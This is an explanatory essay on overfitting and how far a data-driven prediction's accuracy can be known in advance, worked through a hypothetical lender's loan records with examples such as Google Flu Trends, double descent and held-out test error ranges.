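# Overfitting, and how far the accuracy of a data-driven prediction can be known in advance

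## What a data-driven prediction claims, and when the claim can be checked

A data-driven prediction is a statement about something not yet known, based on records of earlier cases. Banks use such predictions to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals to estimate which patients are likely to die after an operation. Generally, people collect past cases whose outcomes are known, use a computer to find a rule linking what was known beforehand to what happened afterwards, and apply that rule to a new case. A rule can match the old cases very closely and still do badly on the next one. Statisticians call the best-known form of this failure overfitting. It is most awkward for people who have to act on a prediction before they can find out whether it was right.

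### A lender and its records

A hypothetical lender has records of 25,000 past loan applications. It granted 10,000 and turned down the other 15,000. Of the 10,000 loans, 1,000 (1 in 10) ended in default. The lender wants to know whether the next applicant would default.

Each loan is a case. Its features are what the lender knew when the borrower applied, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. Its outcome is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A model is a fixed rule, produced from data, that turns the features of a case into a prediction. It can be as short as "predict default if debts exceed half a year's income" or contain millions of numbers. A learning algorithm is a procedure that produces a model from a data set. The same algorithm would produce a different model from a different set of loans, so the algorithm's good reputation is only indirect evidence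 about any particular model.

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction turned out to be. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of predictions that were wrong.

The lender trains the learning algorithm on 8,000 of its loans and holds back the other 2,000. The resulting model gets 160 of the held-back loans wrong, an error rate of 8%. People will therefore call the model 92% accurate, but the meaning of that claim is not obvious.

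### Training error, true error and the gap between them

Training error is the model's average loss on the data that the learning algorithm used to produce it:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and outcome of the $i$-th loan, $\ell$ is the loss, and $n$ is 8,000. Anyone with the records can compute it.

True error is the model's expected loss on new cases from a stated population:

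$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over every case the population might yield, weighted by how often each case occurs. Papers often call this quantity the risk. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call it the expected error and describe it as the performance we would see if we could observe infinitely many cases. Because we can't, people estimate the true error or prove limits on it instead of computing it from real records.

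The generalization gap is the difference:

$$\text{gap}(f)=R(f)-\hat R(f)$$

The gap is usually positive, because the model depends on the same loans used to compute the training error. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, in *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that estimating a fixed model's error on fresh cases is the ordinary problem of estimating an average, whereas the training error is in general a biased estimate. As an extreme example, suppose the model is a table that lists the outcome for each of the 8,000 application numbers, and it predicts repayment for any number not in the table. Its training error is zero, but its true error on new borrowers like the old ones is about 10%, because it misses every default.

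A small gap does not make a rule useful. The rule "nobody defaults" errs on about 10% of the old loans and about 10% of new ones like them, so its gap is close to zero, but it is useless. The lender ultimately cares about the true error, and the gap only measures how far the training error understates it.

### Which population?

The average in the formula for true error is undefined until someone specifies the population the cases come from. The lender could mean the kind of people it lent to in the past, everyone who applied, or the people who will apply next year. The same model can have a different true error in each group.

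The lender knows what happened to 10,000 of its 25,000 applicants, but has no outcomes for the 15,000 it refused. The default rate among all applicants would have been 4% (1,000 in 25,000) if everyone it refused would have repaid, and 64% (16,000 in 25,000) if they would all have defaulted. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling them out takes knowledge about lending, because the repayment records don't cover people who never got a loan. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) treat the general case in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*. They separate the population that generated the data from the "population of prediction interest", and want analysts to say openly how the two might differ, including the possibility that the future will not look like the past.

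*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, with patients from 17 centres in 7 countries. At specialist cancer centres 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres, so someone who called every tumour benign would have been right 74% of the time in the first setting and 90% in the second. The models themselves also separated malignant from benign tumours somewhat better at the specialist centres. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that accuracy is always specific to a place, a time and a way of measuring, and that no model should therefore be called "validated". The title is slightly stronger than their argument, since they grant that good recent results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, though not a guarantee for the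 next hospital.

Most of the mathematics of prediction assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population. "One population" means that old and new cases come from the same pool, with the same mix of people and the same relation between features and outcomes. "Independent" means that, once the pool is known, one loan's outcome carries no information about another's. If a factory closes and fifty of its workers default together, their defaults are not independent, and they give the lender closer to one piece of evidence than fifty.

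Many results need only a weaker condition, called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls a sequence of cases exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order, meaning that $(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ has the same joint distribution as $(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)})$ for every reordering $\sigma$. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, but so do some dependent ones. Suppose the lender shuffles its 10,000 loan files and draws them one at a time. The chance that the first is a default is 1,000 in 10,000. If it is, the chance for the second falls slightly, to 999 in 9,999. The draws are therefore dependent, but they are still exchangeable because the shuffle makes every order of the files equally likely.

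Old and new loans are exchangeable if nobody could pick out the new file better than by chance after all the files, with their eventual outcomes, had been stripped of dates and shuffled together. A recession that might strike all the loans alike makes them dependent but leaves them exchangeable. A recession that begins after the last old borrower has repaid makes them no longer exchangeable, because it can affect only the new loan. The lender can make the 2,000 held-back loans exchangeable with the other 8,000 by shuffling its files before splitting them, but it cannot do this for next year's applicants.

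### Accuracy against a baseline

Even if the population is settled and the 92% is a fair estimate, most of that accuracy reflects the fact that most borrowers repay. A baseline is the score of a simple rule that takes no modelling, and the obvious rule here is to predict that nobody defaults. With 1 default in 10, that rule is wrong on 200 of the 2,000 held-back loans and right 90% of the time. The model is wrong on 160, so fitting it removed 40 of those 200 errors.

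Accuracy can mislead in medicine for the same reason. *Machine learning algorithms*, a commentary on prediction studies, warns that a "naïve" classifier, which puts every case in the most common class, can be highly accurate when the classes are unequal enough. The cardiology guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* gives the example of screening for a rare condition, where a model that predicts the majority class for every patient will have high accuracy but no clinical value.

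The share of errors also hides which errors they are. Two quite different models could each make 160 errors on the lender's held-back loans. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a missed default costs ten times as much as turning away a good borrower:

| Rule | Defaults flagged, of 200 | Good loans flagged, of 1,800 | Errors | Loss, at 10 per missed default and 1 per good borrower refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
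| Nobody defaults | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cautious model | 40 | 0 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Bolder model | 120 | 80 | 160 | 880 |

Two different models can both have an error rate of 8%, so anyone who wants to rely on a prediction should ask for the loss that matches the decision, along with the baseline's loss.

### Overfitting, and what it is easily confused with

A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training data, so that its accuracy on that data overstates its accuracy on new cases. If the borrowers who paid late on the 8,000 loans had applied on Tuesdays by chance, a model that gives lower scores to Tuesday applicants has overfitted.

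The conference abstract *What is overfitting?* (2021) identifies two basic concepts of overfitting. The more widely shared one compares training error with error on test data, or with the lowest error any model could reach. The other relates a model's simplicity to how well it generalizes. A model can overfit in one sense but not the other, since a complicated model sometimes predicts new cases very well.

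Underfitting is the opposite fault, in which the model misses a pattern that would recur in new loans. A model that predicts nobody will default underfits if income and debts do help to predict default. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that underfitting can be detected by evaluating the model on its training data, but performance on that data alone cannot reveal overfitting. A high training error shows the lender that the model has a problem, while a very low one could come from either a good model or a table of application numbers.

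Some prediction error comes from unavoidable noise. Two applicants can have identical files, yet one loses her job the following spring. If 3 in 10 people with that file default, the best available prediction for each of them is "will repay", and it will be wrong 3 times in 10. No learning algorithm can lower that figure using the same features. The error of the best possible rule is called the Bayes error. A high true error may therefore mean that the model is bad, or that the features contain little information about the outcome.

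A model's predictions can also become less accurate because the world changes. Van Calster and colleagues report the case of EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a heart-surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average estimate was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average estimate was 7.6%, so the overestimate had grown from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. The estimates rose because later patients were older, yet fewer of them died; the researchers mention improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare. Overfitting may have contributed to the initial overestimate, but a fixed model doesn't become more overfitted over time, so the growth suggests that something outside the model changed.

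### Before the decision and after it

Follow one loan through the lender's office.

1. **Data.** Loans from earlier years run their course, and each acquires an outcome.
2. **Fitting.** The learning algorithm takes 8,000 of them and returns a model.
3. **Test.** The lender runs the model on the other 2,000 and counts 160 errors.
4. **Decision.** A new applicant asks for a three-year loan. The model predicts repayment, and the lender pays out the money.
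5. **Outcome.** Over the next three years the borrower repays or defaults.

Ex ante assurance means having grounds, before acting on a prediction, to believe it will be accurate. These grounds must exist by step 4. Ex post validation means comparing the prediction with the outcome after the decision, at step 5. Ex ante assurance can also involve real outcomes, because the test at step 3 compares predictions with the behavior of other borrowers whose loans had already ended.

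Ex post validation is slow, and for this lender it is also incomplete. A default may show up within months, but a full repayment takes the whole three years to confirm. Applicants the lender refuses never produce an outcome, so its records can't show which of them were wrongly refused. The result of step 5 also comes too late to have been a reason for step 4.

Fields differ on whether "validation" comes before or after the decision to use a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank supervisors, says that validation generally takes place before a model's first use. One component, "outcomes analysis", compares model outputs with real-world outcomes and can happen during development or long after launch. The medical paper *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* says that the term is ill defined and inconsistently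 used, and that people may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use. The supervisors also say that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

European law explicitly requires ex ante grounds. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to test high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market or into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. *Article 15* adds that the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy. Under the timetable on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the duty to declare accuracy starts on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for others. The points above about populations and baselines all apply to a declared accuracy.

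"Ex ante" also has an older and stricter meaning, which Dominitz and Manski take from Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1930s and 1940s. Wald evaluated the whole procedure, from data to prediction, by its average performance over all the samples it might have received. This evaluates the learning algorithm and can be done before any data arrive, whereas the lender's test evaluates the one model trained on a particular set of 8,000 loans. Dominitz and Manski think Wald's broader evaluation should replace the usual held-back tests, though they concede it is often computationally demanding.

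They recount a disagreement from 2001 that lies behind their proposal. The statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy on test data is the criterion of a good model, and that the theory needs to assume only that the data are drawn independently from a single distribution. David Cox answered that this may be enough when the new situations closely resemble the data, but that prediction under quite different conditions is far more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that a score on held-back data measures true error only if the test cases are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. The two positions are closer than they look, because Breiman's criterion works when these conditions hold and Cox was asking about cases where they don't.

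The lender can check some of this before it makes the loan. It knows whether the 2,000 loans played any part in producing the model, and it can count them. It is harder to establish whether the new applicant belongs to the same population as past borrowers, and the score of 92% cannot be used to determine this. What grounds are there for trusting a prediction when the decision is made, and what does each of them depend on?

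## How models overfit, and how fitting can be restrained

The outcome of every past case reflects both a pattern, such as heavily indebted borrowers defaulting on loans, and noise peculiar to that case. A learning algorithm is given only the combined result. Any adjustment that brings the model closer to the recorded outcomes lowers the training error, whether it captures pattern or noise. New cases share the pattern but have different noise, so fitting the old noise adds error to the predictions.

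### A curve through five measurements

Suppose a seedling grows exactly 2 cm a week, and someone measures it once a week for five weeks. The true heights are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cm. The measurement errors are +1, −1, +1, 0 and −1 cm, so the recorded heights are 3, 3, 7, 8 and 9 cm.

A polynomial of degree $d$ is a weighted sum of the powers of the week number from 0 to $d$, so it has $d+1$ adjustable weights, or parameters. Degree 0 gives a level line, degree 1 a sloping line, and each further degree allows another bend. Least squares finds the weights that minimize the average squared distance between the curve and the readings.

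| Degree | Parameters | Training error | Average squared distance from the true heights | Prediction for week 6 (truth: 12 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.40 | 8.00 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 23.0 |

The training error can't rise as the degree goes up, because setting the extra weight to zero gives the previous curve. The level line underfits. The sloping line already has the right shape, so the bends added by higher degrees only fit the measurement errors. At degree 4 the curve passes through every reading, so it fits all of the measurement error. The week 6 column makes the overfitting look worse than it would between the measurements, because high powers grow quickly outside the range of the data.

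### The optimism of training error

The average damage from overfitting has an exact formula for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, with weights chosen by least squares. Suppose there are $n$ cases and $p$ weights, the true relation is a weighted sum of those features, and each outcome also contains independent noise with variance $s^2$.

The noise in $n$ outcomes can point in $n$ independent directions, and on average it contributes $s^2$ of squared error in each. By adjusting $p$ weights, least squares can match the outcomes perfectly in $p$ of those directions. It absorbs $ps^2$ of the noise and leaves $(n-p)s^2$ as training error. Now imagine new outcomes for the same cases, as if the same borrowers lived through their loans again. The new noise contributes $ns^2$. The old noise in the weights is unrelated to it and adds another $ps^2$. Dividing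 by $n$ gives the averages:

$$\text{training error}=s^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right),\qquad \text{error on new outcomes}=s^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

With 50 cases, 10 weights and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error is 0.8 on the training data and 1.2 on new outcomes. Someone who knew the true weights would average 1.0, so the training error is lower than any rule could achieve on new outcomes. The difference between the two errors, $2s^2p/n$, shrinks as the number of cases grows. If our lender fitted a regression with 20 weights to its 8,000 loans, the difference would be about half a percent of the noise variance.

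The statistician Bradley Efron called this difference "optimism" in 1986, as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts. Efron also found a form that covers other ways of fitting:

$$\text{optimism}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded outcome of case $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction for it, and the covariance measures how much the two move together when the noise changes. The formula follows from expanding the squared error for the old outcome and for a new one, then subtracting one from the other. The squared outcome and squared prediction have the same averages in both expansions, so they cancel. The cross terms differ because the prediction covaries only with the outcome used in fitting.

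Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, note that this result needs no assumptions about the fitted model. Dividing the sum of covariances by $s^2$ gives the model's degrees of freedom. Least squares has $p$ degrees of freedom, where $p$ is the number of weights, and any model that fits every outcome perfectly has $n$, the number of cases.

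Knowing the average optimism, one can add it back. Mallows's Cp, a criterion from 1973, does this for linear regression:

$$C_p=\text{training error}+\frac{2s^2p}{n}$$

In the example with 50 cases, Cp corrects 0.8 to 1.2. For the seedling, with a noise variance of 1, Cp is 6.80 for the level line, 1.42 for the sloping line, and 1.81, 1.89 and 2.00 for the three curves. The sloping line has the lowest value and is the right shape. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, applies the same idea to models that assign probabilities to outcomes. It equals $2p-2\log L$, where $L$ is the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model gives to the recorded data, and lower is better. When the noise is normally distributed with known variance, AIC and Cp rank models identically. AIC also works for outcomes like repaid or defaulted, although its correction is then an approximation that improves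 with more data.

Both criteria assume that the analyst chose the $p$ features before looking at the outcomes. Someone who tries 1,000 features and keeps the 10 that fit best fits much more noise than $p=10$ implies. Efron's formula still holds when applied to the whole procedure, including the search, but the covariances are then hard to calculate.

Cp also answers a slightly different question from the lender's. It estimates the error on new outcomes for the old cases, whereas a new applicant brings new features too. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proved that with least squares the average error on new cases is at least as large. If the features are normally distributed and the linear form is correct, their result puts it at $s^2(n-1)/(n-p-1)$. With 50 cases and $s^2=1$:

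| Parameters | Training error | New outcomes, old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 5.44 |
| 48 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 49.00 |

The distinction hardly matters with 10 parameters, but with 48, Cp would miss nearly all of the error. Rosset and Tibshirani offer a corrected criterion, but it requires the noise variance. They calculate that estimating this variance from the same data makes the criterion's own variance about 16 times larger when there are half as many parameters as cases.

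### Bias and variance

A bad prediction can come from a model that is too rigid or from one that follows the noise. To separate the two, imagine collecting the data many times over, with new noise each time, and fitting a model to each collection. Bias is the distance between the average of those models' predictions and the truth. Variance measures how much the predictions scatter around their own average. For squared error,

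$$\text{expected error}=s^2+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

where $s^2$ is the noise that no model can predict. For the seedling with $s^2=1$, a level line has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 0.2, for a total of 9.2. The sloping line has no bias and a variance of 0.4, for a total of 1.4. The degree 4 curve has no bias either, but its variance is 1 and its total is 2.0. These totals are for new readings in the same five weeks.

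Making a model more flexible can increase both its bias and its variance on new cases, although textbooks usually teach that it lowers bias and raises variance. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, shows this with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of the $k$ most similar past cases and is most flexible at $k=1$. At that setting the model has no bias on a case already in the data, because the nearest neighbour is the case itself. A new case has no exact match, and several neighbours around it may represent it better than the single nearest one. In Curth's simulation with 100 training cases, raising $k$ from 1 at first lowered both bias and variance on new cases. Too much flexibility can therefore make predictions worse even when the outcomes contain no noise.

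### Restraints and their costs

The most direct restraint is a penalty on the size of the weights, a form of what the field calls regularization. The learning algorithm then minimizes

$$\text{training error}+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$$

where the $w_j$ are the weights and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. Large weights must now reduce the training error enough to justify their size, so the model responds less to each individual outcome. The price is bias. Take one weight whose true value is 1, with an estimate of variance 1. Halving the estimate gives a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the true value is 3, halving raises the error to 2.5. Since nobody knows the true value, people usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on part of the data and scores on the rest.

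The penalty can also be larger for some weights than for others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fitted polynomials of degree 15 with a penalty that increased with the power, so that the fit used high powers only where the data required them. On three test problems, and at every data set size, the penalized polynomials did at least as well as unpenalized polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15.

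Early stopping works on algorithms that improve a model in small steps. These algorithms often learn broad patterns first and the peculiarities of single cases later. The analyst checks the error on a validation set during training and keeps the model from the point where that error was lowest. This leaves fewer cases for fitting, and stopping too soon leaves part of the pattern unlearned. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found that early stopping could help when other restraints were absent, but did not necessarily help on a standard set of small images.

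Averaging several models reduces variance because their separate mistakes partly cancel. If each of $m$ models has variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\rho v+\frac{(1-\rho)v}{m}$$

With 100 models, $v=1$ and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 0.31. Ten thousand models would barely improve on it, since averaging can't remove mistakes that the models share. Any bias they share also remains, and a hundred models are harder than one to explain to an applicant who has been refused. Still, averaging has a good practical record. *Forecasting in social settings*, a review by Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), lists the benefit of combining forecasts among the older findings that have held up.

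More data reduces overfitting without adding bias. With 10 weights and 500 cases instead of 50, the training error averages 0.98 and the error on new outcomes averages 1.02. But a model of the wrong shape stays biased however many cases it is fitted to, and new cases take money and time to collect. Our lender waits up to three years for each outcome. It could add older loans instead, but borrowers and the economy may have been different then.

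### Google Flu Trends

Makridakis and colleagues describe two mistaken assumptions behind decades of sophisticated forecasting in business and economics. Forecasters assumed that the model with the best fit to past data would forecast best, and that past relationships would continue unchanged. In early comparisons, simple formulas that Robert Brown had developed for navy inventories beat much more elaborate models. The simple methods overfitted less, and changes in the world also affected them less. (Some elaborate methods have since caught up, including neural networks where data are abundant.)

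Google Flu Trends suffered from both problems. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from Google searches what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness, sooner than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived. David Lazer and colleagues reviewed its record in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) and noted that the system's developers had screened 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points.

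With about 50 million candidate terms, close matches will turn up by accident. If only one irrelevant term in a million tracked the official figures as closely as a real flu term, there would still be about 50. The developers had removed terms about high school basketball, which, like flu, has its season in winter. Lazer and colleagues thought this should have been a warning, and described the early version as part flu detector and part winter detector. That version missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which came outside the usual season.

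Google revised the model that year, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues found that even CDC data several weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu levels than the model did.

Overfitting probably doesn't fully explain the later errors. Google kept changing its search service, for instance by suggesting further searches to users, which altered how often people searched for flu terms whether or not they were ill. The record of errors doesn't show how much each cause contributed. But because the model's terms were chosen from 50 million candidates, its close match to past flu figures was weak evidence from the start that it would predict later ones. Counting only the terms in the final model would have hidden this.

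### When a perfect fit does no harm

Modern neural networks, models built from layers of simple calculations with up to billions of weights, often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. This conflicts with the reasoning so far, which implies that a model that fits noisy outcomes perfectly should predict badly.

Zhang and colleagues showed how little the training error says about such models. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. In one version they replaced every training label with a random one, so there was nothing to learn, and the networks still fitted the labels. These results are from networks trained without a weight penalty or randomly cropped copies of the images:

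| Network | Parameters | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | true | 100% | 52.4% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | true | 100% | 76.1% |
| Inception | 1.65 million | true | 100% | 85.8% |

Training accuracy is the same in every row, while test accuracy ranges from chance to quite good. The parameter count doesn't explain the differences either, since the plain network has the most parameters and does worse than the other two on true labels. Restraints helped only modestly. Together, the weight penalty and cropped images raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.8% to 89.1%.

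In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) fitted models of increasing size to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, continuing past the point of perfect fit. Test error fell, then rose to a peak where the number of parameters equalled the number of images. At the peak the model had no predictive ability. With still more parameters the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. The researchers named this pattern "double descent" and also found it in neural networks and in averages of decision trees.

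The peak is the same effect as the error of 49 in the regression with 48 parameters and 50 cases. When a model has just enough parameters for a perfect fit, there is typically only one such fit, and it may require huge weights to match every noisy outcome. With many more parameters, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and the algorithm can return one with small weights. In an example from Belkin and colleagues with ten data points, the measure of weight size was about 695 for a model with 40 features and about 159 for one with 4,000, which also produced a visibly smoother curve. Collecting more data can therefore temporarily increase the error of an unpenalized model of fixed size, by moving the model onto the peak.

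Small weights aren't always enough. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the perfect fit with the smallest weights predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. Roughly, the features must vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the pattern, and faintly in a great many others. The fit can then spread the noise over the faint directions, where it hardly affects predictions for new cases. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

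$$s^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right)$$

to the error, where $k$ is the number of strong directions and $R$ is the effective number of faint ones. When the faint directions all vary equally, $R$ is simply their number. With 100 cases, 2 strong directions and 10,000 equally faint ones, the bracket comes to 0.03. With only 200 faint ones it is 0.52. A further condition is that the total variation of the features must be small relative to the number of cases, or the fit distorts the pattern as well. These are conditions on the data, so the harmlessness of a perfect fit on one problem can't be assumed on another.

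### How recent work explains these results

Researchers still disagree about how surprising this is. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls double descent a "striking departure" from the classical picture. Curth argues that double descent does not strictly contradict the classical theory, because much of that theory concerns new outcomes for the old cases. On that measure, every perfect fit has the same expected error, $2s^2$, so a second descent is impossible. The table for 50 cases is consistent with this, as the error on new outcomes is already 1.96 at 48 parameters.

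Curth's point matters in practice when records are coarse. If the lender stores income and debts in broad bands, many new applicants will have the same file as an earlier borrower. In the earlier example, 3 in 10 people with a given file default. A model that has memorized the outcome of the one past borrower with that file will be wrong about the next such applicant 42% of the time ($2\times0.3\times0.7$), against 30% for the best available prediction. Extra parameters can't reduce this error, because a perfect fit has to reproduce the past borrower's outcome.

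Wilson argues that none of this is unique to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power, can fit pure noise perfectly but also describe structured data reasonably well. On this view, the number of functions a model could represent matters less than which ones the fitting procedure favours, and a preference for simple functions is most of what prevents overfitting. Wilson adds that long-established bounds on error, based on how far a model can be compressed, already explain the behaviour.

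In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to the appeal to simplicity. Classical theory proves that a small gap between training and test error is likely when the whole class of candidate models is limited. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model, and that simplicity depends on how one describes the model. The family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has one parameter and looks as simple as possible, but its capacity is infinite by the standard measure.

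Wilson's bounds apply to individual models, but they give a good guarantee for any model that the analyst ranked highly before seeing the data, simple or not. So the guarantee comes from ranking the models in advance. A preference for simple models leads to good predictions only if the real pattern is simple in the same sense, and I think Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the pattern's simplicity is an assumption about the world.

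A high training error is normally a sign of underfitting, but there are exceptions to that as well. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, constructed a linear problem in which good predictions require a bad fit. In its smallest version there is one training case, with the outcome 1. One of its features carries the signal, and many others are irrelevant. With 1,000 irrelevant features and a signal of strength 100 in their notation, their formulas give:

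| Rule | Training error | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fit the training case exactly | 0 | 0.83 |
| Best multiple of the training case | 81 | 0.09 |

The exact fit attributes most of the outcome to the irrelevant features and gives the signal only 9% of the weight it should have. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises this to 91%, but the model then predicts 10 for a training case whose outcome was 1. On new cases the irrelevant features take different values and contribute much less. The set-up is artificial, and Ranade and Sahai show that a nonlinear method can avoid the bad fit. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a good model must at least match its training data.

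The lender can check whether a low training error is evidence of accuracy by repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment on its own data. It shuffles the 8,000 repayment outcomes randomly among the loans and fits the model again. If the training error is still near zero, the algorithm would have produced that figure whatever the borrowers had done, so a low training error on the real outcomes is no evidence of accuracy. If the error on the shuffled outcomes stays close to 10%, the error from predicting no defaults, then a much lower error on the real outcomes does suggest a pattern. To estimate how often the model will be wrong on new borrowers, the lender still needs loans that were not used in the fitting.

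## Measuring accuracy on data held back from fitting

The lender fitted the model without the 2,000 loans it had set aside. The model is already fixed when the lender runs it on them, so an error on one of these loans is exactly as likely as an error on any other new loan from the same population. The share of errors among the 2,000 will be somewhat too high or too low by chance, but it is not biased in either direction.

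This reasoning works for a model with any number of parameters, and the lender doesn't need to know how the learning algorithm works. But it holds only if the lender tests once. If the lender studies the 160 errors, changes the model to avoid them and tests again on the same loans, those loans have become part of the fitting, and the second score will probably overstate the model's accuracy.

### The precision of one test

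Each held-back loan is either an error or not, so the number of errors varies like the number of heads in 2,000 tosses of a biased coin. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured error rate and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times 0.92}{2000}}\approx 0.006$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured error rate and $m$ the number of held-back loans. That is 0.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives 8% ± 1.2 points, or 6.8% to 9.2%. The 95% refers to the method: if the lender could repeat the test on many fresh sets of 2,000 loans, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the model's true error.

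This range uses the bell-shaped normal curve as an approximation, which is good with 160 errors and poor with 3. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound that needs no approximation. For independent losses between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(|\text{measured error}-\text{true error}|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $t=0.030$, so the range is 5.0% to 11.0%. It is much wider because the formula holds for every loss between 0 and 1, including losses that vary far more than these. For right-or-wrong losses, the range can also be calculated without approximation from exact coin-tossing probabilities, which here give nearly the same range as the normal curve.

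| Held-back loans | Usual 95% range around 8% | Hoeffding's range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±2.4 points | ±6.1 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.2 | ±3.0 |
| 8,000 | ±0.6 | ±1.5 |
| 32,000 | ±0.3 | ±0.8 |

Both formulas depend on the square root of $m$, so halving the range takes four times as many test loans. The lender has only 10,000 loans with known outcomes, so testing on 8,000 of them to reach ±0.6 points would leave 2,000 for fitting.

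A model can be better than the baseline of predicting that nobody defaults even though Hoeffding's range for the model's error includes the baseline's 10%. Both were tested on the same 2,000 loans, so it is more informative to compare them on the loans where they disagree. The cautious model in the earlier example flagged 40 defaults and no good loans, so it was right in all 40 disagreements. Its error is 2.0 percentage points lower than the baseline's, with a usual 95% range of ±0.6 points. The bolder model disagreed with the baseline on 200 loans and was right on 120 of them. Its advantage is also 2.0 points, but the range is ±1.4.

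The loss should match the decision, but the choice of loss also affects how precisely a given test set can measure it. With the earlier costs of 10 for a missed default and 1 for a good borrower refused, the bolder model loses 0.44 per loan, give or take 0.09. This uncertainty is about 20% of the estimate, compared with 15% for the error rate, because 80 missed defaults make up 800 of the total loss of 880. The model catches 60% of defaulters, give or take nearly 7 percentage points, since only 200 of the held-back loans defaulted.

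### Which cases to hold back, and how many

A random split can estimate a model's accuracy on more loans of the same kind, but the goal is often to predict outcomes for a new group or a later time.

Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, gives the example of predicting students' marks. Holding back individual students measures how well the model predicts for other students at schools already in the data. To measure how well it would predict at a new school, the analyst has to hold back whole schools. Likewise, a lender about to open new branches should hold back whole branches, and should always keep all of a borrower's loans together, either in the data used for fitting or in the data held back.

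The measured error rate is also less precise when the test cases fall into groups with correlated errors. Suppose the 2,000 test loans come from 40 branches with 50 loans each, and errors at the same branch have a correlation of 0.02. The variance of the measured error rate is larger by a factor of $1+49\times0.02$, or almost 2, and the range widens from ±1.2 to about ±1.7 points.

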